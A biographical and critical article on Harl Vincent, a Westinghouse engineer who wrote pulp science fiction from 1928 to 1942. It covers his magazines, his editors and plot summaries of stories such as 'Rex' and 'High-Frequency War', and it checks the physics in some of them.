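# Harl Vincent: Engineer and Pulp Science-Fiction Writer

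## Engineering work and first stories, 1893 to 1929

Harold Vincent Schoepflin (1893–1968), an American mechanical engineer, wrote science fiction as Harl Vincent. He wrote for the pulps, cheap fiction magazines printed on wood-pulp paper that were the main market for American science fiction from 1926 to the 1940s. They bought more than seventy of his stories between 1928 and 1942, and he was popular with their readers, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vincent, Harl*. His best-known story now is probably "Rex" (1934), about a robot that takes power. Anthologists reprinted it in 1963, 1984 and 1988. He was among the first writers to come to science fiction through a science-fiction magazine, having read *Amazing Stories* before he sold to it.

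### Turbine rooms and sales offices

Schoepflin came from Buffalo, New York. The SF Encyclopedia gives his birth date as 19 October 1893, but Telltale Books' *Harl Vincent*, a list of his stories in date order, gives 18 October. He went to a technical high school and then to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, an engineering college in Troy, New York, which he left before the end of his first year to marry. He and his wife, Ruth Hoff, had a son and a daughter. He went on to become a mechanical engineer at Westinghouse, one of the big American makers of electrical machinery, where he specialised in installing and testing large apparatus. Later he moved into sales engineering and rose to manage a local steam division. The details of his schooling and some of those about his career come from "Meet the Authors", a column that *Amazing Stories* ran in December 1938.

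To install and test a machine, an engineer from the manufacturer went to the customer's site, oversaw the assembly, ran the machine under load and measured whether it produced the power specified in the contract. A sales engineer had to find out what machinery a mill or a power company needed and then persuade it to buy.

Vincent described one of his testing jobs in a note to readers published with his story "The Devil Flower" in May 1939. In 1919 he spent more than a week on powerhouse tests at a large chemical plant in Massachusetts. The powerhouse stood beside the railway sidings where acid gushed from overhead spouts into tank cars, and the fumes drifted into the turbine room. The staff kept all the exposed machinery and the switchboards coated with grease. Someone had warned him to leave his watch at the hotel. Within a day or two the fumes had corroded his pocket knife, his keyring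 and the buckles of his garters.

Vincent asked the chief engineer which of the acids was the most dangerous to handle, and was surprised to hear that it was carbolic acid, or phenol, because the skin absorbs it quickly and the blood carries it to the heart. A workman on a late shift had recently slipped and put one leg knee-deep into a tank of it. His foreman cut away the trouser leg, washed the skin with a high-pressure hose and told him to run to the dispensary, less than a hundred yards away. In the morning they found his body, at most halfway there. Vincent wrote that he had never forgotten it, and twenty years later he had the hero of "The Devil Flower" kill a monstrous plant with injections of phenol.

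The note shows one way Vincent's engineering work got into his stories. He picked up a fact on a site visit, remembered it down to the distance the man had run, and eventually found a plot for it.

The usual account of why Vincent started writing comes from DeMarco (2017), *Harl Vincent, Pulp Engineer*, a blog post by an editor who has been bringing his work back into print. Vincent read an issue of *Amazing Stories*, wrote a story of his own for fun, and was surprised when the magazine accepted it. He was 34 when it was published. DeMarco names no source, so we have only his word that Vincent wrote the story for fun and was surprised by its acceptance.

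### Gernsback's magazines

Hugo Gernsback, a New York publisher of radio and popular-science magazines, launched *Amazing Stories* in April 1926 as the first magazine to print only science fiction. He called the genre "scientifiction", meaning stories that also teach or predict science. At first he had to fill the pages with reprints. Amazing Stories' *Amazing Histories, Spring 1928* (2019), part of a retrospective on the website that now carries the magazine's name, quotes him admitting that at the launch "we had no original manuscripts at all". By the spring of 1928 new manuscripts were arriving and Gernsback was printing more of them. Vincent's first story, "The Golden Girl of Munan", appeared in the June 1928 issue.

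His second story was listed first on the contents page of the September issue of Amazing Stories. The issue cost 25 cents and carried the motto "Extravagant Fiction Today - - Cold Fact Tomorrow". The magazine paid its contributors on publication. Several pages of advertisements came before the fiction. The Coyne Electrical School of Chicago promised earnings of $60 to $200 a week after ninety days' training. The American School offered a home course in electricity designed by engineers from Westinghouse, General Electric and other firms, and guaranteed a refund if the course didn't lead to a better job. The National Radio Institute ran a full-page advertisement about a man who had once thought radio was a plaything and now made over $100 a week. The advertisers evidently expected readers who wanted the kind of work Vincent already did.

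Gernsback sold *Amazing Stories* and its companion, *Amazing Stories Quarterly*, in 1929 because of bankruptcy, according to HiLobrow's science-fiction timeline *Radium Age* (2022). Amazing Stories' *Wonder Histories, June 1929* says he lost control of the magazine. His associate editor, T. O'Conor Sloane, succeeded him there. Within a few months Gernsback started *Science Wonder Stories*, whose first issue was dated June 1929. He added *Air Wonder Stories* the same year but merged it into another magazine in 1930.

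This gave writers two customers instead of one, and Vincent sold to both. Telltale Books lists two stories by him for 1928 and nine for 1929. It gives the last of the nine as "The Colloidal Nemesis", while other lists call it "The Colloidal Menace". Six of the nine went to *Amazing Stories* or the *Quarterly*, and the other three went to Gernsback's new magazines. In the summer of 1929, "Venus Liberated" appeared in the *Quarterly* and "The Menace from Below" in the second issue of *Science Wonder Stories*. *Air Wonder Stories* published "The Yellow Air-Peril" and Vincent's portrait in September, and "Through the Air Tunnel" in October. The title "The Yellow Air-Peril" plays on "yellow peril", the period's phrase for a supposed Asian threat to the West.

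### Mars, Florida and the videophone

"The War of the Planets", a sequel to "The Golden Girl of Munan", appeared in January 1929. SFBook's bibliography, *Harl Vincent*, lists the two stories as the Professor Nilsson series, and DeMarco has reissued them in one volume. The SF Encyclopedia credits the sequel with an early use, perhaps the first, of the word "videophone" in genre science fiction, though the idea of a telephone with a picture was older.

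"The Ambassador from Mars" (September 1928) came between these two. Its hero, Frank Chandler, is a successful architect who is sick of his clients. The Neloia, golden giants from Mars, abduct him to save him from a breakdown. An old friend of his who has lived among them for six years suggested it. They teach him their science in "mental impression laboratories". Their planet is dying, and the Breggia raid them at night. These are forty-foot reptiles with human heads, descended from Neloia who fled underground from earthquakes. While exploring the caverns, Frank learns that a weed poisons the Breggia, and the Neloia turn it into a weapon and win. He goes home and spends two years preparing for the Martians to move to Earth, during which he becomes Ambassador Extraordinary to them. Then Mars explodes with everyone on it. The narrator adds that this may have spared them from seeing a terrible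 war on Earth from 1963 to 1966.

The reviewer in Amazing Stories' *Amazing Histories, September 1928* finds the story's Mars dull and thinks Vincent was imitating Edgar Rice Burroughs, who wrote the best-known Mars adventures of the day, without Burroughs's gift for romance. The exception is a scene in which Frank, in the dark, overhears a mother Breggia scolding and mourning her dying son, and for a page the monsters seem human. The reviewer suspects that this depth is accidental, since the scene is there to let Frank find out about the weed. That seems right, because Vincent makes no further use of the sympathy once Frank has the information.

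"The Seventh Generation", in the winter 1929 *Quarterly*, starts much closer to his own trade. An inventor learns to send electric power along a beam, and in 1930 he uses it to drive a dirigible from America to Paris. Professor Claude Graham improves the apparatus until the beam can also carry objects, which break down into molecules at one end and reassemble at the other. A mishap with a kitten proves that living things survive the trip. A second beam, of far higher frequency, moves things through time, and Graham has already used it to visit 1450 and the Revolutionary War. He wants to combine the two beams, and he sends the engineer Robert Wright and an assistant, George, who land in the sea off Florida in 2132.

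After that the story contains little engineering. Wright finds a pleasure city on the site of old Sarasota and meets Eileen, the double of a woman he once lost to a rival. She is the rival's descendant, and an old family curse has predicted the generation in which Wright would arrive. Her father, who runs the city like a heartless corporation, locks him up, and in his cell Wright gives up his hopeful view of the future. This is the character's change of mind, and no statement by Vincent shows that he shared it. The father dies of rage. Wright gets home, finds that he dreamed the adventure, and meets the original Eileen, who never married after all.

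The Amazing Stories website's reviewer traces the plot to H. G. Wells's *The Sleeper Awakes*, also sees a Wells novel as the source of "The War of the Planets", and thinks Vincent cared more about the romance than about prediction. The issue that carried the story opened with a guest editorial by Frederick Dundas Stewart, who argued that a good scientifiction story could teach a scientific principle better than any textbook and complained that writers too often neglected this for flights of fancy. Vincent's story would have satisfied Stewart only in the few pages about its beam.

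### How a Vincent plot works: "The Menace from Below"

The fullest example from these years is "The Menace from Below" (July 1929), which Amazing Stories' *Wonder Histories, July 1929* retells at length. On a spring morning in 1935, the engineer Ward Platt reads in a newspaper that a subway train with more than 500 passengers has left a Brooklyn station and vanished. He and his partner, Charlie Frazee, decide to investigate. Meanwhile Tony Russell, the president of a television company, finds a shady financier, Van Alstyne, dead with no visible cause. The body soon dissolves into mist, leaving a heap of clothes, and Tony calls in Ward and Charlie.

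Ward, as a test engineer would, proposes using Tony's equipment to put a television transmitter on every train that enters the tunnel, so they can watch from somewhere safe. A train disappears with Van Alstyne's daughter Margaret on board, then another with Tony and Charlie, and this time the watchers see it happen. A violet haze gathers round the cars. The floor of the tunnel vanishes, the train sinks slowly into a bright space underneath, and a moment later the tracks are back in place.

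Up to this point it is a detective story in which engineers investigate. The culprit is also an engineer, Jeremiah Talbot, formerly of the Union Electric Company and believed dead for seven years. Once he appears, the plot advances through his lectures. Talbot tells his captives how he and a notorious scientist, Ainsworth, crashed their plane in Labrador, sheltered from a blizzard in a cave, and discovered a world of caverns under North America inhabited by millions of ape-men. He then shows them around. The two men have atomic-powered aircraft and a force that disintegrates matter. They can also move people and things through the fourth dimension, which explains what happened to the trains and to Van Alstyne, who died because he stayed in it too long. Underground there is a great body of water beneath a green vault, where glowing patches of mineral serve as suns.

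Talbot finally explains that he and Ainsworth mean to exchange the minds of the ape-men for those of the subway passengers, breed a race of supermen and conquer the surface. When Margaret protests, Talbot, whom Vincent writes as a villain, replies that it makes no difference because few people who ride the subway are of her class. The supermen soon turn on their makers. Ainsworth is killed, then Margaret's brother, then Gorth, an ape-man who has befriended the captives. Gorth dies longing for the wife and two children of the man whose memories he carries. Talbot, also fatally hurt, has a change of heart and helps the survivors escape.

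The Amazing Stories reviewer remarks that an earlier writer would have made do with one such idea, while Vincent adds one after another, but this kind of story sold very well. The ideas are more connected than a list of them suggests, since the fourth dimension explains both of the opening mysteries. The ending is weaker. Ward's cameras find the villains but play no part in defeating them, and Talbot and Ainsworth are brought down by their own creatures. Vincent's engineers are good at finding out what is going on, but they tend not to bring about the endings. The tyrant of "The Seventh Generation" is brought down by his own temper, and in "The Ambassador from Mars" the planet blows up before the hero's careful plan can work.

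He went back to the caverns in "The Return to Subterrania" (*Science Wonder Stories*, April 1930). According to the SF Encyclopedia, the fourth dimension offers a way to make some amends in this story.

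## Stories for Amazing and Astounding, 1930 to 1935

Vincent published 46 stories from 1930 to 1935, about three-fifths of those Telltale Books lists for him up to 1942. The table groups them by magazine and counts a three-part serial as one story.

| Year | *Amazing Stories* and its *Quarterly* | *Astounding Stories* | Other magazines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1931 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
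| 1932 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 1933 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1934 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1935 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 6 | 46 |

Forty of the 46 stories went to two magazines, *Amazing Stories* and *Astounding Stories*. Vincent had been selling to *Amazing* since 1928. *Astounding* began in January 1930, and its second issue, in February, included his "Old Crompton's Secret", about an ill-tempered recluse in a small Pennsylvania town. He also had a story in *Amazing* that month. In January 1932 he had one story in each magazine and a third in the winter *Amazing Stories Quarterly*.

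The two other stories of 1930 were his last for Gernsback. According to HiLobrow, by 1934 Gernsback's *Wonder Stories* paid less than *Astounding* and sometimes paid late or not at all, which may be part of why Vincent stayed away. In 1931 he sold "Beyond the Dark Nebula" and the serial "Red Twilight" to *Argosy*, a weekly pulp that printed every kind of fiction. These seem to be his only two appearances there, although the SF Encyclopedia lists *Argosy* among the magazines where he published frequently.

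### What the editors bought

T. O'Conor Sloane was 77 when he took over *Amazing* in 1929. Lester del Rey, a science-fiction writer and later a historian of the field, remembered him as an able scientist whose ideas had become outdated. *Sloane's Second-Hand Robots*, an article about the robot stories Sloane bought, quotes del Rey's complaint that Sloane repeatedly scolded readers for taking space flight seriously.

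Sloane bought stories about it all the same. Vincent's "The Explorers of Callisto" and "Callisto at War", named after a moon of Jupiter, ran in successive issues in early 1930, and "Roadways of Mars" followed in 1932. Sloane also bought undersea adventures such as "Tanks Under the Sea" (January 1931), which the SF Encyclopedia finds overcomplicated in the same way as Vincent's stories about caverns. But he couldn't offer good money, and *Sloane’s Second-Hand Robots* blames the magazine's decline partly on his editing and partly on its poor rates.

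In 1929 the publisher William Clayton wanted more titles. One possibility was a historical pulp, which his editor Harry Bates despised. Bates went to a newsstand to look for an alternative, saw a copy of *Amazing Stories* and proposed a science-fiction magazine, which became *Astounding*. *Robots of Adventure*, an article on the robot stories in Clayton's *Astounding*, retells this account from Bates himself. Bates had little or no background in science and did not share Gernsback's zeal for teaching it. He wanted adventure in outer space, with more plot and fewer long explanations.

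Clayton's other magazines suggest the publisher's taste. The March 1931 issue of *Astounding Stories* lists nine of them, including *Ranch Romances*, *Cowboy Stories* and the detective magazine *Clues*, and puts the monthly demand for Clayton magazines at more than two million copies. The publisher guaranteed that the stories would be "clean, interesting, vivid" but made no promise about their science. Amazing Stories' *Astounding Histories, February 1930* describes bold heroes, scheming villains and threats to the whole planet throughout the issue that carried "Old Crompton's Secret".

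Bates found that many science-fiction writers couldn't write pulp adventure, and he cultivated the ones who could. He printed eleven stories by Vincent in 34 issues, so he presumably thought Vincent was one of them. The contents page of the August 1931 *Astounding Stories* described the hero of "The Moon Weed" as fighting plant-beasts that he had let loose from the Moon himself.

Clayton's business failed in 1933. Street & Smith, a larger pulp publisher, bought *Astounding* and made F. Orlin Tremaine its editor. Late that year Tremaine announced that he wanted "thought-variants", his label for stories built on an unfamiliar idea. A month later Charles Hornig, the 17-year-old editor of *Wonder Stories*, declared a "New Policy" against stories that only reworked old ideas.

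According to HiLobrow, one of Tremaine's thought-variants was Donald Wandrei's "The Blinding Shadows" (May 1934), about an invasion from another dimension. Tremaine also printed more traditional fiction, such as Jack Williamson's space adventure "The Legion of Space", which ran in *Astounding Stories* for six months from April 1934.

Vincent got through the change of owner without much trouble. He had a story in *Astounding* by November 1933, "Telegraph Plateau", and six more by June 1935. The title of one, "Lost City of Mars" (February 1934), would have suited Bates. The April contents page of *Astounding Stories* (1935) advertised "Prowler of the Wastelands" by describing an almost human creature named Miracle who would soon be able to talk, whereas Bates's contents page had advertised a fight.

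### "Free Energy"

Of Vincent's titles from these years, "Free Energy" (*Amazing*, September 1930) is the closest to his work as an engineer. The August 1930 issue of *Amazing Stories* introduced the story by describing the ordinary dynamo, whose rotating armature generates the power people already use.

An armature is a set of wire coils. When a turbine turns it in a magnetic field, a voltage appears in the coils, and a current flows as soon as somebody connects a load. The current then produces a magnetic force that resists the turning. The more power the customers draw, the harder the turbine has to push. An engineer can write the balance as:

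shaft power = electrical output + losses

A dynamo that is 95 per cent efficient needs 1,000 kilowatts at the shaft to deliver 950 to the wires. The other 50 kilowatts turn into heat in the coils, the iron and the bearings. Vincent had tested this kind of machinery for Westinghouse and would have known these losses from his own readings.

"Free energy" can mean two things. One is power that needs no purchased fuel, such as power from a river, which is physically possible. The other is a machine that drives itself and still has power to spare, which is impossible because its losses would have to be below zero. Better coils or a cleverer armature can only bring the output closer to the input. A fictional inventor who wants more than that has to tap an outside source, and the soundness of the story's physics then depends on that source.

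### The city in grey denim

"Gray Denim" (*Astounding*, December 1930) takes place in the 22nd century, in a city of eighty levels where clothing shows rank. The workers wear grey, the police red and the ruling rich purple. Robots of steel, glass and copper, which the narrator calls "soulless and brainless", work in the lowest levels. They prepare synthetic food that no human hand touches, and they mix the chemicals for making clothes. Visitors romp through these levels and laugh at the robots.

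Robots also look after the babies and children. The reviewer in *Robots of Adventure* thinks this largely explains why the purples are so heartless, and is surprised that Vincent didn't have the robots and workers compete for jobs. The reviewer suggests that the robots may do work that is beneath even the greys.

But the workers may have a worse problem than competition for jobs, because the narrator says the machines have made the wearers of purple independent of labour. Workers can normally put pressure on a ruling class by refusing to work, but that threat weakens when machines supply the rulers' food and clothing. The robots have no wishes and take no side, so they matter because of who owns them.

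Vincent's "Power" appeared in *Amazing* in January 1932. *Astonishing Stories*, a new magazine, published its sequel, "Master Control," in April 1940.

*Robots of Adventure* describes the trilogy as being about socialist politics, but Vincent's own politics can't be inferred from the stories' colour scheme. A divided society gave pulp writers a villain and a grievance in the first few pages. Seven months after "Gray Denim", *Astounding* printed "The Revolt of the Machines" by Nat Schachner and Arthur Leo Zagat, in which pleasure-seeking "Aristos" rule over "Prolats" and robots do nine-tenths of the work.

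### Invisible robots for sale

In "Terrors Unseen" (*Astounding*, March 1931), Eddie Vail is on holiday when he sees a young woman, Lina Shelton, attacked by something invisible. Her father is secretly developing invisible war robots, and he takes Eddie on as an assistant. Shelton loses control of the robots, which run away one after another.

Eddie discovers that a former employee, Carlos, has betrayed Shelton and built a separate power unit. The trail leads to a gangster chief named Cadorna. At the end, two invisible robots fight a duel, Shelton agrees to give up his experiments and go back to New York, and Eddie and Lina become a couple.

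This is a story about theft. The robots escape Shelton's control, but a rival has a second power unit, which is enough to explain their escape without supposing that they have acquired wills of their own. Like a machine gun, they work for whoever has them. Shelton's promise therefore settles less than the happy ending suggests, because it binds only him, and a former employee has already learned enough to build a vital part of the system.

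Vincent's engineering shows most clearly in his description of a war robot before it is coated with invisibility paint, which *Robots of Adventure* quotes. The machine closely resembles those that a firm called Universal supplies for heavy manual labour, with the same jointed limbs, the same clamps and hooks for lifting and hauling, and tentacles for grasping. It carries machine guns front and back, like the models that guard prisons. Its spiral headpiece is an antenna. Its two apparent eyes, a new feature, are the lenses of a stereoscopic film camera, which takes two slightly different pictures so that a viewer can judge depth.

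Somebody who sold machinery might imagine a robot this way. Universal has a basic model, customers order it with different fittings, and Shelton has adapted one for a new market. Even the camera is sensible, because a remote operator would need to know how far away things were.

The paint is much less convincing. To make a robot invisible, it would have to let an observer see whatever was behind the robot. Ordinary paint can only change how a surface reflects or absorbs light, so even the blackest coat would leave a dark silhouette. The camera adds another difficulty, because a lens has to bend light and the film has to absorb it. Paint that covered the lenses and let all the light pass undisturbed would leave the robot blind, but if the lenses were left bare, an alert victim could spot two small circles of glass.

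### "Rex" and the machine in charge

The robot in "Rex" (*Astounding*, June 1934) is a surgeon that takes power itself. The story runs about twelve pages near the back of the issue, according to the page numbers in Margins' online contents list, *Astounding Stories, June 1934*. Murray Leinster's much longer "Sidewise in Time" opened the issue.

Readers of Vincent's two main magazines had already met several machine rulers. In "The Revolt of the Machines", the engineer Keston builds a fifty-foot thinking robot to control all the others. He expects it to free the few remaining Prolats from supervising machinery, but the Aristos decide to kill the Prolats, since nobody will need them. Keston switches the robot on, and it slaughters the Aristos and takes over the world. The surviving Prolats flee to the polar ice and eventually destroy the robot's control centre by melting a glacier above it.

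*Amazing* had its own versions. Miles J. Breuer's "Mechanocracy" (April 1932) puts a computer brain at the head of a world government. Its subjects have become too submissive to think of attacking it, so it has hardly any guards, and two men manage to blow it up. In Francis Flagg's "The Mentanicals" (April 1934), the invention of a mechanical brain-cell leads to floating robots that do all of humanity's work and then throw off their masters. The robots keep the inventor alive for 1,500 years as a kind of god, though they no longer pay him any attention.

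"The Mentanicals" came out only two months before "Rex", so a robot seizing power was hardly a new idea by the standard Tremaine had set. Making the robot a surgeon was fresher, since Vincent's earlier robots had cooked, hauled loads, minded children and carried guns. A surgeon has to make decisions about an unconscious patient who has agreed to be cut open, so people who let a machine operate on them would already have given it a good deal of authority.

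A robot that takes power gives a pulp writer a strong villain and a large threat, whatever the writer thinks about real machines. The plot alone therefore can't establish that Vincent meant such a story as a warning about intelligent machines.

Jack Williamson's experience is a caution against assuming that pulp writers intended symbolism. In his "The Doom from Planet 4" (*Astounding*, July 1931), Martian robots prepare to conquer the Earth, yet only a year earlier he had written a story making fun of people who wanted to escape from machinery. Looking back in the 1970s as a professor of English, he was struck by the contrast. He recalled that when he wrote the stories he was "simply trying to write good pulp fiction, with no thought of symbolism". Vincent may have intended more than that, but only a statement from him would show it.

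Machines play very different roles in the stories. In "Gray Denim" they keep a ruling class comfortable, in "Terrors Unseen" they are stolen goods, and in "Rex" one of them becomes the ruler. Given this variety, Vincent probably had no settled doctrine about robots.

### "The Challenge from Beyond" and the gap after it

In September 1935 Vincent contributed to "The Challenge from Beyond", a round-robin story in which each author continued from the last. *Fantasy Magazine*, a science-fiction fan magazine, had asked for the story. The other authors were Stanley G. Weinbaum, Donald Wandrei, E. E. Smith and Murray Leinster. The same issue carried a second round-robin with the same title, a weird tale by H. P. Lovecraft, Robert E. Howard and others.

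Vincent appeared alongside strong writers. Weinbaum had become famous the year before with "A Martian Odyssey", whose friendly Martian was quite unlike the usual pulp monster. Wandrei had written "The Blinding Shadows" for Tremaine. Smith was the leading writer of large-scale space adventure and, like Vincent, also worked in a technical field, as a food scientist for a doughnut company.

Vincent's last stories in the professional magazines before a gap of more than three years in the lists were "The Plane Compass" (*Astounding*, June 1935) and "Parasite" (*Amazing*, July 1935). The next title in Telltale's list is from November 1938.

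The market explains at most part of this. *Amazing* went from monthly to bimonthly in 1936, which halved the number of issues Sloane had to fill. Gernsback sold *Wonder Stories* in February of that year, and its new owner moved it towards action stories, which Vincent had supplied to Bates for three years. *Astounding* was still appearing every month, and its editor had bought three stories from Vincent in the first half of 1935. Vincent still had buyers to try, so he may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the magazines.

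## The return of 1938, the wartime stop and the last stories

The bibliographies and short biographies of Vincent don't explain the gap after 1935. His engineering salary meant he could afford to stop, but that was just as true when he was selling ten stories a year.

Vincent returned to print in his two old magazines. *Astounding* published "Return of the Prowler", evidently a sequel to "Prowler of the Wastelands", in November 1938. In December, *Amazing* published "Prince Deru Returns" and a "Meet the Authors" column in which he described his career. Both magazines had new editors by then.

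### Campbell, Palmer and the newcomers

Street & Smith appointed John W. Campbell, a leading science-fiction writer, to edit *Astounding* in September 1937, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr*. He kept the job until his death thirty-four years later. SF Magazines' *Astounding Stories v20n02, October 1937*, a review of the last issue before he took over, notes that his changes were gradual at first. The magazine's "Golden Age" didn't begin until July 1939.

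The publisher Ziff-Davis bought *Amazing* in January 1938 and a month later hired Raymond A. Palmer, a 27-year-old fan and writer. Tellers of Weird Tales' *Fantastic Adventures* (2013) dates his editorship from June.

The two editors made nearly opposite demands of an engineer. Campbell wanted accurate science, while Palmer disliked long passages of it. Palmer would cut them or condense them into footnotes, according to Johnny Pez's blog post *A deep look at "Undersea Prisoner"* (2010). He did this to two passages in Vincent's "Undersea Prisoner" (*Amazing*, February 1940). Pez, who has put several of Vincent's stories online, restored both passages to the text, so his version differs slightly from the one Palmer printed.

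The story uses a real design by the Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard for an undersea balloon, a steel cabin hung under a float full of a liquid lighter than water. Petrol, which Piccard eventually used, weighs roughly 300 kilograms less per cubic metre than seawater, so a float of 100 cubic metres can lift about 30 tonnes, including the float's own weight. The float doesn't need thick walls because liquids hardly compress. In Vincent's version, a Professor Augustine builds the craft around 2007 and surfaces to television cameras and circling gyrocopters. The war delayed Piccard's own machine until after 1945.

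Vincent also had many more magazines to try than in 1935. The market now supported three that printed only reprints, which Amazing Stories' *The 1941 Retro Hugo Awards* leaves out of its list of 1940 fiction. Most of the newcomers paid poorly, and even Campbell paid modestly. According to a reader's comment under Rubin (2011), *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 5*, Campbell paid Lester del Rey a cent a word for one 1939 story, plus a bonus of a quarter of a cent. At the basic rate, 6,000 words earned $60.

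The table includes five crime and spy stories that Telltale Books leaves out of its list.

| Year | *Astounding* | *Amazing* and *Fantastic Adventures* | Other science-fiction magazines | Crime and spy pulps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1939 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1940 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 1941 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1942 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 25 |

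Of the nine stories in the fourth column, *Marvel Science Stories*, *Super Science Stories* and *Astonishing Stories* published two each, and *Science Fiction Quarterly*, *Captain Future* and *Comet* published one each. None of these six magazines had existed when he dropped out of the field. The crime and spy stories appeared in five magazines, among them *Detective Fiction Weekly* and *Thrilling Spy Stories*. He published more stories in 1940 than in any other year, but only four of the twelve appeared in the two magazines that had printed most of his work before 1936.

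### Stories from the power house

Some of the new titles come from Vincent's trade. One is "Condenser Pit Murder" (*Detective Fiction Weekly*, 23 December 1939). A condenser turns the steam leaving a turbine back into water, and it often sits in a pit under the machine. Vincent had managed a steam division, so he presumably knew the setting very well.

"Power Plant" (*Astounding*, November 1939) is about building what Rubin calls the first commercial power plant. Such plants had been running since the 1880s, so Vincent must have had a new kind in mind. Rubin, who was reading through Campbell's *Astounding* issue by issue, ranked the story last of the six in the issue. He admits that he gave up after a few pages because there was too much technical detail and too little story, despite some hints of sabotage. He therefore can't judge the plot well, but his description of the opening as heavy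 is probably fair.

"High-Frequency War" (*Astounding*, February 1940), which Johnny Pez (2009) has reprinted, has less engineering detail. The United States is fighting a Quadruple Alliance that attacked in about 1974 with radio weapons. One of the victims, a tramp called Pinky after the colour of his beard, has lost his memory and is partly crippled, but keeps trying to enlist. One cold night he heads for a lit basement window and the hum of machinery, and collapses on the steps. An invisible barrier protecting the building would have killed him if Slim Harvey, the engineer who runs the power plant, hadn't hauled him inside. Upstairs, a Dr Buckley is working on a secret weapon for the government.

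Pinky falls asleep beside the machines and wakes to find one of them groaning and smoking. He goes looking for Slim and finds him tied up in a dark corner. Slim knows the machine is "only an overloaded generator" and won't burn out, but he is worried about the people who overloaded it. Buckley and two enemy agents are using the power to shut down the defensive barriers at the front so the Alliance's air fleet can get through.

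Each time they do it, radiation from a transformer repairs some of the damage to Pinky's brain. After the second time, he remembers that he is the real Buckley. The man at the controls is Vardos, a former assistant who left him for dead and took his place. Slim draws the agents' fire while Buckley runs to a set of controls that Vardos never learned to use. These controls disable the ray guns, and the two friends win the hand-to-hand fight that follows.

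The overload is the best piece of engineering in the story. Any power the weapon uses in the laboratory comes from the generators in the basement, where an experienced operator would notice the extra load at once. Slim works out that this is why the plotters lured him upstairs and tied him up. Vincent gives his villains a practical reason to get rid of the engineer first, one that somebody who had spent his working life around generators would think of.

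The weapon itself is shakier. Buckley explains that it sends out many radio frequencies at once, which "heterodyne", or mix to produce new ones. Mixing is real, and radio sets of the time depended on it. Two signals at 1,000 and 1,010 kilohertz can produce a third, called a beat, at the difference between them:

beat frequency = 1,010 − 1,000 = 10 kilohertz

Buckley claims "an almost infinite number of beat notes". Ten frequencies make only 45 pairs, so they give at most 45 different beat notes, and only nine if the frequencies are evenly spaced. There is also no reason to think any of them would cure amnesia. Vincent apparently knew that the explanation sounded implausible, since when Buckley asks whether it isn't all simple enough, Slim tells him that it isn't, but that it will have to do.

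Johnny Pez (2009), in *Taking aim at "High-Frequency War"*, estimates that Vincent wrote the story in August or early September 1939. He bases this on two Isaac Asimov stories that Campbell printed about five months after accepting them. Pez also calls Vincent an interventionist, meaning someone who wanted America to act against the dictatorships before they reached it. The story fits that view, but Pez cites no statement by Vincent to support it, and an invasion was a good plot for a writer of any politics when war was breaking out in Europe.

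"Neutral Vessel", a month earlier, is about a war that Earth has stayed out of for two years. Martian agents hijack the *Spirit of Terra*, an 80,000-ton passenger liner, and send it accelerating towards Venus, which it will hit at nearly 800 miles a second. Johnny Pez (2009), in *neutral vessel ahoy*, sees the story as Vincent's response to Campbell's demand for accurate science. Vincent doesn't give the size of the explosion. Pez puts it at roughly 10,000 megatons and invites readers to check his sum:

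energy = ½ × mass × speed² = ½ × 73 million kg × (1.29 million m/s)² ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ joules

A megaton is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the answer is nearer 14,000 megatons, and Pez's figure was a little low. The speed is reasonable too. A ship accelerating steadily at one Earth gravity would reach that speed in about a day and a half, after some 52 million miles, which is often about the distance between Earth and Venus. Vincent may well have done the calculation, although no known engine could keep up that acceleration for so long.

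### Out of *Astounding*, then out of print

Campbell printed six stories by Vincent in twenty issues. Three of them appeared between January and June 1940, but the June story, "Deputy Correspondent", was the last.

Johnny Pez suggests that both science and science fiction were leaving Vincent behind. Radio waves had been exciting in Gernsback's day, but other writers were already using atomic bombs and rockets, and "High-Frequency War" has neither. Campbell's own interests support this view. Rubin reports that in the issue that carried "Power Plant", Campbell told readers about the discovery of uranium fission and hoped that nobody would manage to release the energy on a useful scale until the war in Europe was over.

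It is a plausible explanation for why Campbell stopped publishing Vincent, though Vincent may simply have stopped sending him stories. Johnny Pez also suggests that Campbell rejected "Undersea Prisoner" and "Master Control" before other editors took them. He presents this as speculation, based on the assumption that a writer would try the most prestigious magazine first.

Other editors kept buying his stories. Six more science-fiction stories appeared after "Deputy Correspondent", including "Lunar Station" (January 1941) in *Comet*, which Tremaine, his old editor at *Astounding*, now edited. "Crime by Chart" followed in *Exciting Detective* in March 1941. He then published nothing for fifteen months, until *Amazing* ran one more story, "Voice from the Void", in June 1942. After that he published nothing for more than twenty years.

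SFBook's *Doomsday Planet*, a review of his only novel, says the reasons for this silence seem to be unrecorded. The SF Encyclopedia dates the stop to the Second World War, and war work would have been a good reason for an engineer to give up a sideline. But his output had already dropped from twelve stories in 1940 to three in 1941, all dated March or earlier, and America didn't enter the war until that December. The war may have ended a habit that was already fading. Johnny Pez (2009), in *"Old Crompton's Secret" and "The Copper-Clad World" by Harl Vincent*, calls the writing a hobby, and Vincent had another income, so he didn't need a dramatic reason to drop it.

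### Los Angeles and *The Doomsday Planet*

Vincent later moved to Los Angeles, where he joined the Los Angeles Science Fantasy Society, one of the oldest science-fiction clubs, and went to local conventions. He also belonged to the Count Dracula Society, a club for admirers of horror and Gothic fiction founded in 1962, so he was at least in his late sixties when he joined. His activities in either club are harder to establish. *Harl Vincent*, his entry in the science-fiction fandom reference work Fancyclopedia 3, mentions no club office, convention appearance or fan magazine.

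Tower Books published *The Doomsday Planet* in 1966 as a 141-page paperback priced at 50 cents. Author Wars' *The Doomsday Planet* notes that the cover has the words "First Paperback Edition". This suggests an earlier hardback, but the bibliographies list none.

Jack Donley joins the *Meteoric*, a trading ship bound for Mars, because his fiancée, Mera, vanished on the same route aboard an earlier ship. A stream of cosmic energy drags the *Meteoric* off course to a planet called Ormin. On the way in, a throbbing like a heartbeat sends most of those on board into a stupor. Donley, a Martian and a scientist named Randall are among the few who stay awake, and they land the ship.

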